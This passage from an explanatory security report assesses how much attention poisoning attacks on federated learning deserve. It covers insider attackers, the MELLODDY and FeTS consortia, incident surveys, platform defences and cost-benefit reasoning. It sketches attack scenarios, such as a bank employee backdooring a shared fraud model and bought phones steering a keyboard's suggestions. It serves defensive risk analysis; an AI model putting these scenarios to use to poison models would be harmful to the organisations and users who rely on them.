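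Other researchers make similar assumptions. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) says model poisoning is possible only in cross-device systems, because it assumes that the members of a consortium are trusted and under contract. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) calls poisoning a less serious problem for organisations because attackers are less likely to compromise an organisation than a phone. *XFED* rejects attacks coordinated across several organisations as unrealistic because the attacker would have to break into several secure networks.

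These arguments are convincing against an outsider who needs to control many members, but one member may be enough for an attack. A dishonest company doesn't have to hack anything to poison its own updates, because it already runs the computers that produce them. One such attack, model replacement, can work in a single round if the server doesn't limit the size of updates.

The sceptics also contrast poisoning with large data breaches, which they describe as short-lived and limited to stealing information. They cite three news stories about collections of stolen passwords, which are poor evidence of how long intruders stay inside banks or hospitals. Some intruders have stayed for months. Those who entered the American health insurer Anthem in early 2014 went undiscovered for almost a year. The thieves who stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 had been in its network for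 months, and their malware tampered with its payment software to hide the transfers. These cases show that attackers can stay in such organisations and change how their software behaves, but not how often this happens.

### Poisoning by the members' customers

The sceptics did test data poisoning by an organisation's customers. A bank learns from its customers' records, so someone could supply false data by opening accounts instead of breaking into the bank. The researchers simulated 50 organisations with equal numbers of customers. A small percentage of the customers were malicious, and each malicious customer supplied 100 times as much data as an average customer. The researchers either spread the malicious customers evenly across the organisations or concentrated them in a few.

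Suppose ten banks have 10,000 customers each, and 0.1 percent of all customers are malicious. With the same amount of data per attacker as in the study, the two arrangements look like this:

| | Spread evenly | All at one bank |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious customers at each affected bank | 10 | 100 |
| False share of that bank's data | 9% | 50% |
| Weight of that bank in the average | 10% | 18% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues report that malicious customers did not noticeably lower accuracy, even with plain averaging, whether they were spread across the organisations or concentrated in a few. Honest customers outweighed them within each organisation when they were spread out, and the other organisations outweighed the few affected ones when they were concentrated.

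This is fairly good evidence that customers cannot easily ruin a large consortium's model. The study even let them flip labels, which they usually cannot do because staff at a real bank normally decide whether to label a payment as fraud. A criminal can still create a false label by committing a fraud that nobody notices.

The experiment provides much less evidence about dishonest members. If all organisations count equally, one that holds only false data has about 2 percent of the influence with 50 organisations, compared with 10 percent in a group of ten. Like the sceptics' other tests, the experiment would not have detected a backdoor. It also relied on the assumption that organisations train on everything their customers provide. If they removed mislabelled records, an attacker could try misleading examples with correct labels, an attack the sceptics left to future work.

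### Four ways to attack from inside

*Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) classes both the server and any participant as insiders. It describes insider attacks as generally stronger than attacks by people who intercept messages or use the finished model. In a consortium, it also matters whether the attacker is the member itself, one of its employees, an intruder or a software supplier, because the consortium's contract may bind only the member. The table gives a rough assessment of each type of attacker.

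| Attacker | Access | Motive | Chance of detection | Do contracts deter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue employee | One member's data, and perhaps its training software | Money or a grudge | Good if colleagues check changes, poor if one person runs the training | Partly, through fear of dismissal or prosecution |
| Dishonest member | All of its own data and software | Harming rivals, or biasing the model in its own favour | Poor without outside audits, because it controls its own records | Yes, if the others could prove what it did |
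| Long-term intruder | Whatever it can reach at one member | Fraud, sabotage or payment from a rival | Depends on that member's security staff | No, but they can require better security |
| Attacker in shared software | Potentially every member and the server | The same as the intruder's | Poor until someone examines the code | No, but they can require the supplier to check its code |

#### A rogue employee

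An employee could profit most clearly by poisoning a fraud-detection model. If ten banks train a shared model, a data scientist at one of them could add records that label an unusual kind of payment as genuine. If the backdoor works, an accomplice can make fraudulent payments of that kind through any of the ten banks. The other nine would have no record of the false data, and their investigators might never suspect someone at a different bank.

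Employees can evade a bank's controls for a long time. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion after a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, hid unauthorised trades for more than a year. An attack on a training program would require different skills, but it could also succeed if few colleagues understood the work well enough to check it.

#### A dishonest member

MELLODDY's developers considered whether a member company might poison the training and decided that the companies had no real incentive to do so. Oldenhof and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a company that falsifies its training data can lower its own accuracy more than anyone else's. Their risk analysis therefore covers only companies that follow the training procedure but try to learn their rivals' secrets.

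The argument holds for a company that needs a good model and can only attack it by making it worse for everyone. It is weaker for backdoors, because a member that knows which inputs trigger one can avoid them. It also doesn't apply to an employee or intruder who has no use for the model.

MELLODDY's private final layers make backdoors harder, because an attacker can change what the shared layers produce for a certain molecule but can't easily predict how that will affect the output of a rival's private layer. However, the platform also lets companies share the final layer for some tasks, such as standard safety tests by outside laboratories, and a backdoor would be easier to aim at those tasks.

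The members with the most influence may also lose the least if the project fails. In FeTS, the four largest sites each trained a model on their own data, starting from the same public model. Pati and colleagues found no significant difference between the combined predictions of these four models and those of the final shared model. Those sites had no obvious reason to harm the others. But if a large company in a commercial consortium gained little from the shared model while its smaller rivals gained a lot, it might prefer the project to fail.

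#### Compromised shared software

Members of a consortium often run the same software, so an attacker who alters it could reach all of them at once. In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds network software, which about 18,000 customers had installed. *XFED* lists compromised software updates among the ways an attacker might reach many federated clients.

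Robust aggregation offers no protection when every site's update is poisoned in the same way, because the median update is then poisoned too. *OpenFL* reports that FeTS relied on a shared platform that used the open-source OpenFL library. The platform also gave sites automatic tumour outlines for specialists to correct. If an attacker made those outlines slightly too small and busy specialists missed it, many hospitals would train on the same error without anyone tampering with the training program.

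### What two consortia did to protect themselves

MELLODDY and FeTS both checked their software, but they made different choices about who could see what.

| | MELLODDY | FeTS |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Ten competing drug companies | 49 training sites, mostly hospitals and cancer centres |
| Software | Audited and verified client and server code | Open-source code, which the sites' security teams could review |
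| Data preparation | A shared program and manual, including checks for implausible values | A shared program and detailed instructions for outlining tumours |
| Individual updates | Hidden from the server by secure aggregation | Combined inside secure hardware |
| Trust between members | Rights and permissions for each role | Personal contact between sites |

These controls give some protection against altered software and accidental errors, but less against a member that deliberately supplies plausible but false data. Secure hardware, for example, can show that the server is running the agreed program, but it cannot show that a hospital's tumour outlines are correct.

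FeTS shows how hard false data can be to notice. One of its members, Site 48, trained on scans with wrongly outlined tumours. During training, the organisers caught data errors only when the errors clearly lowered the shared model's overall score. They found the problem at Site 48 after training ended, by looking for sites where the model scored unusually badly on local test scans.

The shared model continued to improve despite these errors. Pati and colleagues suggest that Site 48 did little harm because it had only 46 cases, about 0.8 percent of the data at the training sites and in the public dataset. They don't know how much better the model would have been without the errors. The result is reassuring about small, accidental mistakes, but we can't infer much from it about a site with 8 percent of the data whose staff chose their errors to do damage.

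The organisers' method of finding the problem would also be unreliable against an attacker. They noticed something was wrong because Site 48 reported its poor scores honestly, and a malicious site could report normal scores instead.

### Checks that a few known members make possible

A consortium can investigate its members in ways that a keyboard app can't investigate its users. It can require members to sign their updates digitally, which shows who sent each update and that nobody changed it on the way. If members also keep their data, software versions and random seeds, an auditor can rerun a chosen round and compare the result with the signed update. A clear mismatch would suggest model poisoning. An update trained on false data would pass this test, so the auditor would also need to compare some training records with the original laboratory results or scans.

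Members can test the shared model on their own data and compare it with a model they trained alone, as the ten companies in *MELLODDY* did. Each member then at least knows whether joining was worthwhile. But a careful attacker could halve the benefit without anyone noticing, as long as the shared model remained better than the members' own.

A consortium benefits from a test set that no training member controls. FeTS kept six sites out of training and gathered 332 of their cases in one place to test the models. A member that poisoned its updates could not alter those results by reporting false scores, but the test would not reveal a backdoor on inputs missing from the set.

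Protecting trade secrets makes some of these checks harder. Oldenhof and colleagues report that someone who sees a single company's update can tell with more than 90 percent accuracy whether the company trained on a particular molecule. Secure aggregation protects against this by hiding individual updates, including suspicious ones.

Even testing the model without one member can reveal that member's update. If the server knows the sum of ten updates and then computes the sum without company A, it can subtract one from the other to get company A's update. Leaving out two companies at a time would reveal only their combined update, but would make it harder to tell which of them caused a problem. Proofs like those in RoFL could still enforce a bound on each update's norm.

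### When the honest member is the outlier

Robust rules work less well in consortia whose members hold very different data. Suppose nine general hospitals send values of 0.06, 0.07 and so on up to 0.14 for one parameter. A children's hospital sends 1.00 because its patients' scans look different. Plain averaging gives 0.19. The median and a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end both give 0.105, so the children's hospital has almost no influence. This would be the right result if an attacker had sent the 1.00, but the rules cannot distinguish the two cases.

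Differences between honest members can also help an attacker hide. In an extreme case, ten updates all have length 1 and point at right angles to one another, so any two are $\sqrt{2}$ apart. If one is malicious, it is no further from its neighbours than the honest ones are, so Krum has no basis for rejecting it. The prediction tasks of the drug companies in MELLODDY overlapped little, so their honest updates may also have differed a lot.

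Norm bounding handles unusual members better because it limits the length of an update regardless of its direction, although these members may need to send longer updates for the model to learn something new from them. But one malicious member in ten is a higher fraction than those at which norm bounding has been reliable in tests.

A consortium can at least ask an unusual member for an explanation. Site 48 shared a small sample of scans, which contained similar labelling errors. A children's hospital could likewise show the other members some of its scans, with patients' details removed, before they decided whether to limit its updates.

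## How much research and engineering attention the threat deserves

An attack can be possible without deserving much attention. An operator with one month for security work could use it to defend against poisoning, or to deal with stolen passwords and unpatched servers. The right choice depends on how often people attempt each kind of attack, how much harm it does and how much work it takes to prevent.

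### The record of incidents

The evidence on how often attackers poison deployed federated systems is mostly indirect, because the main studies of real attacks cover machine learning as a whole. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) reviewed the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or an attacker who calculated gradients. They were not looking for poisoned federated models, so their result doesn't settle whether there have been any.

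Such an attack could easily be missing from the database. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) explains that the database's entries come from journalists, users and researchers, who can report only what they notice. Few people would notice that their keyboard's suggestions had become 3 percent less accurate. An operator would notice a collapse in accuracy, but could restore an earlier copy of the model without telling anyone.

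A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there are 50 independent federated systems and no public report of an attack on any of them. Write $a$ for the chance that someone has attacked a given system and $r$ for the chance that an attack becomes public. The chance of seeing no reports is

$$(1-ar)^{50}.$$

If every attack becomes public, the probability of seeing no reports falls below 5 percent once $a$ exceeds about 6 percent. If only one attack in ten becomes public, $a$ could be as high as 58 percent before the probability falls that low. The lack of reports is therefore reasonable evidence against frequent, conspicuous attacks but very weak evidence against inconspicuous ones.

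### What practitioners fear and what they have met

Surveys can reveal incidents that never became public. For an early survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations and found that most lacked the tools to protect their models or to detect and respond to attacks. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports that these organisations feared poisoning more than any other attack.

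Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners about security incidents they had experienced with their AI systems. About 17 percent said that someone had circumvented one of their systems, but many of the incidents they described were data breaches or ordinary security failures. Only two people (1.4 percent) described poisoning. One gave few details. The other said that a partner company's staff, who were labelling training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Neither description mentions federated learning.

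A third person had seen something that resembled poisoning. A new model performed worse than the old one because a badly configured filter had made one family of malware too common in the training data. An operator whose model gets worse may also find it hard to tell an attack from an accident.

The survey also asked why people considered poisoning relevant or irrelevant to their work. The most common reason for dismissing it, given in 14 replies, was that outsiders could not reach the training data. In eight replies, respondents doubted that an attacker would be motivated enough, and in five they relied on people to check the data. The operator of a keyboard app can't rely on restricted access or human checks, because users write the training data and the operator never sees it. The low level of concern in the survey is therefore a poor guide to the risk of poisoning in federated learning.

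*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed another 271 practitioners about what an attacker could reach. About 72 percent said outsiders had no access to their training data. In most of the poisoning papers compared with these answers, the attacks altered 10 to 30 percent of the data. Fewer than 11 percent of respondents drew that much of their data from public sources, where an attacker might tamper with it, and around half drew less than 10 percent or none from them.

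The researchers suggest that the small number of vulnerable systems may help explain why so few incidents are known. But up to 30 percent of respondents took more than 30 percent of their data from public sources, and an attack that needs 10 percent could work on those systems too. Research and practice do differ, but by less than a comparison of matching ranges suggests.

Newer evidence is limited. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) states that its industry sample is too small to represent the whole industry.

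### Attackers who use simpler methods

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the easiest method that works, which is seldom one that researchers study. They obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the team found tricks that had been known for decades.

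This sample contains pages the detector was unsure about, so it could be missing the most successful attacks, whether simple or sophisticated, because those would have fooled the detector completely. The researchers' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Their other evidence suggests that skill can replace computation. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the teams that came first and third relied only on their knowledge of the subject, using 320 and 608 queries respectively. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, so query counts alone don't measure the time people spent.

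This evidence concerns attacks on finished models, but the argument about effort also applies to federated learning. Typing false text on unmodified phones is much easier than replacing an update inside Gboard. Apruzzese and colleagues report that practitioners have not prioritised defences against adversarial machine learning because real attackers use simple tactics. Testing is still worthwhile, but this finding is a reason to start with simple attacks.

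### What the platforms offer

The software operators build on is another sign of their priorities. Chen and colleagues compiled the list of 14 platforms below. A simulator is for experiments, while a framework also supports real deployments.

| Platform | Developer | Type | Poisoning defence listed | Differential privacy listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFF | Google | Simulator | None | Yes |
| FLUTE | Microsoft | Simulator | None | Yes |
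| FATE | WeBank | Framework | None | No |
| IBM FL | IBM | Framework | Krum | Yes |
| MindSpore Federated | Huawei | Framework | None | Yes |
| PySyft | OpenMined | Framework | None | Yes |
| FedLearner | ByteDance | Framework | None | No |
| FedScope | Alibaba | Both | Krum, Bulyan and others | Yes |
| PaddleFL | Baidu | Both | None | Yes |
| FedScale | University of Michigan | Simulator | None | Yes |
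| FedML | University of Southern California | Both | None | Yes |
| FedLab | UESTC, China | Simulator | None | Yes |
| PFLlib | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Simulator | None | Yes |
| Flower | University of Cambridge | Simulator | Krum, Bulyan | Yes |

The list of platforms shows no poisoning defence for eleven of them, but it shows differential privacy for nine of those. Differential privacy that protects each client as a whole normally involves shortening long updates, so some of these platforms may already use a form of norm bounding. The list is also partly out of date, since many of the descriptions it cites are from 2017 to 2022.

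One explanation for the missing defences is that operators have considered the risk and judged it low. MELLODDY's developers, for example, concluded that its member companies had no real incentive to poison the model. In a 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues found that organisations had more security measures in place if they had experienced or expected attacks, which is consistent with organisations responding to risk.

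The other explanation is neglect. In the same survey, people who knew more about attacks on machine learning worried about them more, so some of those who weren't worried may not have known about the attacks. In the 2023 survey, respondents' knowledge of security was not significantly related to how much access outsiders had to their data and models.

Each explanation is probably right for some operators. A company that has written down why it omitted a defence has made a decision that others can check, while one that accepted its platform's default settings may not have made a decision. Chen and colleagues add that operators also omit defences because many are complicated, need a lot of computation or require extra infrastructure.

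### What new papers still assume

Research published in 2026 still often assumes powerful attackers. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) proposes a defence that looks for malicious updates by compressing each one and measuring what the compression loses. The defence allows for any share of malicious clients short of a majority, and in the main tests 9 of 25 clients (36 percent) are malicious. The same share of the smallest Gboard population would be 288,000 phones.

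*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) simulates 40 to 300 clients, 5 to 45 percent of them malicious. The attacker coordinates the malicious clients through a central server and knows which defence to evade.

Such tests have a legitimate purpose. Shome and Eiers point out that a defence that compares clients with the majority must assume that most clients are honest, because a malicious majority could define what looks normal. Testing with nearly half the clients malicious can expose weaknesses that would be hard to see with only a few attackers.

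The tests are much less useful for choosing a defence for a phone app. With 25 clients, a single attacker makes up 4 percent of the total, which is 40 times the sceptics' limit for data poisoning. Researchers who want their results to guide operators could keep the extreme test and add one with many clients and very few attackers.

### Comparing the cost of attacks and defences

The case for giving poisoning less attention is partly about money. Let $q$ be the probability of an attack, $H$ the harm it would do and $s$ the share of that harm a defence would prevent. A defence that costs $C$ is worthwhile if

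$$q\,s\,H > C.$$

In the sceptics' tests on CIFAR10, median aggregation lowered accuracy by 2.4 points when there was no attack. If an attack would lower accuracy by 10 points and the median would prevent all of that loss, the median would be worth using only when the probability of an attack was above 24 percent. Norm bounding caused no measurable loss of accuracy in the same tests, so a much lower probability of attack would justify using it.

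Other drawbacks of defences are harder to quantify. In *FLAegis*, Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues (2025) note that rules such as Krum and the trimmed mean require the operator to specify the number of malicious clients, which operators seldom know. They also warn that some methods of detecting attackers need too much computation for devices with limited resources. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly says that most defences against gradient-based attacks on network intrusion detection systems require substantial resources and achieve little.

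Inflated claims can also draw effort away from more likely threats. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, mainly from the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS. In some cases, academics carried out the attack without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. These demonstrations prove that an attack can work, but they shouldn't count as evidence that criminals use it.

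The same formula can justify more attention when the stakes are higher. Suppose a backdoor in a shared fraud-detection model would cost a group of banks $50 million, the chance of one is 1 percent a year, and certain controls would prevent half of the loss. The banks could reasonably spend up to $250,000 a year on those controls. A record of deployments that are mostly keyboards and research consortia would be a poor basis for setting $q$, because attackers have a much better reason to target a payment system.

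Defences also take years to reach products. Krum dates from 2017, but most of the platforms in the table don't list it. An operator who waits for the first confirmed attack may have to redesign, during the attack, how clients enrol and how the server combines encrypted updates. Some of the work is also useful without an attacker, because a rule that tolerates malicious updates can limit the damage from broken devices or honest labelling errors like those at Site 48 in the tumour project.

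Official guidance covers poisoning but leaves operators to decide how much attention it deserves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology included poisoning by federated clients in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, but the taxonomy doesn't estimate how likely an attack is. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, whose rules for high-risk systems have yet to take effect, calls for measures against poisoning "where appropriate". Grosse and colleagues consider those two words crucial because their 2023 survey found that what an attacker can access varies widely between systems.

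### A threat model that others can check

Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to describe the attacker's goal, knowledge, abilities and strategy in relation to the whole system, and to include the cost of people's time. For federated learning, a useful description needs at least the seven items below. The example is a hypothetical keyboard app attacked by a company that wants to embarrass a rival.

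| What to report | In the example |
|---|---|
| Population | 500,000 genuine phones, about 20,000 of them available at any time |
| Enrolment checks | The server accepts only certified phones, which excludes emulators but not phones the attacker buys |
| Malicious fraction | 1,000 bought phones, or 0.2 percent of all enrolled phones |
| Selection | 1,000 available phones at random in each round, with 100 rounds a day |
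| Access | The attacker can enter false text but has not changed the software |
| Goal | Make the keyboard suggest an insult after the rival's name |
| Attacker's gain | Damage to the rival's reputation among the 1 percent of users who type its name |

The attacker can keep its phones available all day, which raises their share of available phones to 4.8 percent (1,000 of 21,000). An average round therefore includes about 48 of them. A test with 0.2 percent of each round malicious would understate the threat by a factor of about 24, while one with 36 percent would greatly exaggerate it.

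The attacker's goal matters just as much. About 5,000 genuine users type the rival's name, but only around 200 of their phones are available at any time, so the attacker's phones outnumber those available five to one.

The description also suggests a simple defence, which is to let each phone take part only once a day. The attacker's phones could then fill at most 1,000 of the day's 100,000 places, or 1 percent, provided enough different genuine phones are available to fill the rest. About 990 of the remaining places would go to genuine users who type the rival's name, roughly matching the number of attacker's phones. The phones can enforce this limit themselves because the attacker has not changed their software.

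At $25 each, the phones would cost $25,000, or $5 for every genuine user who types the rival's name. The attacker would also have to pay for wages and electricity, and would risk a lawsuit.
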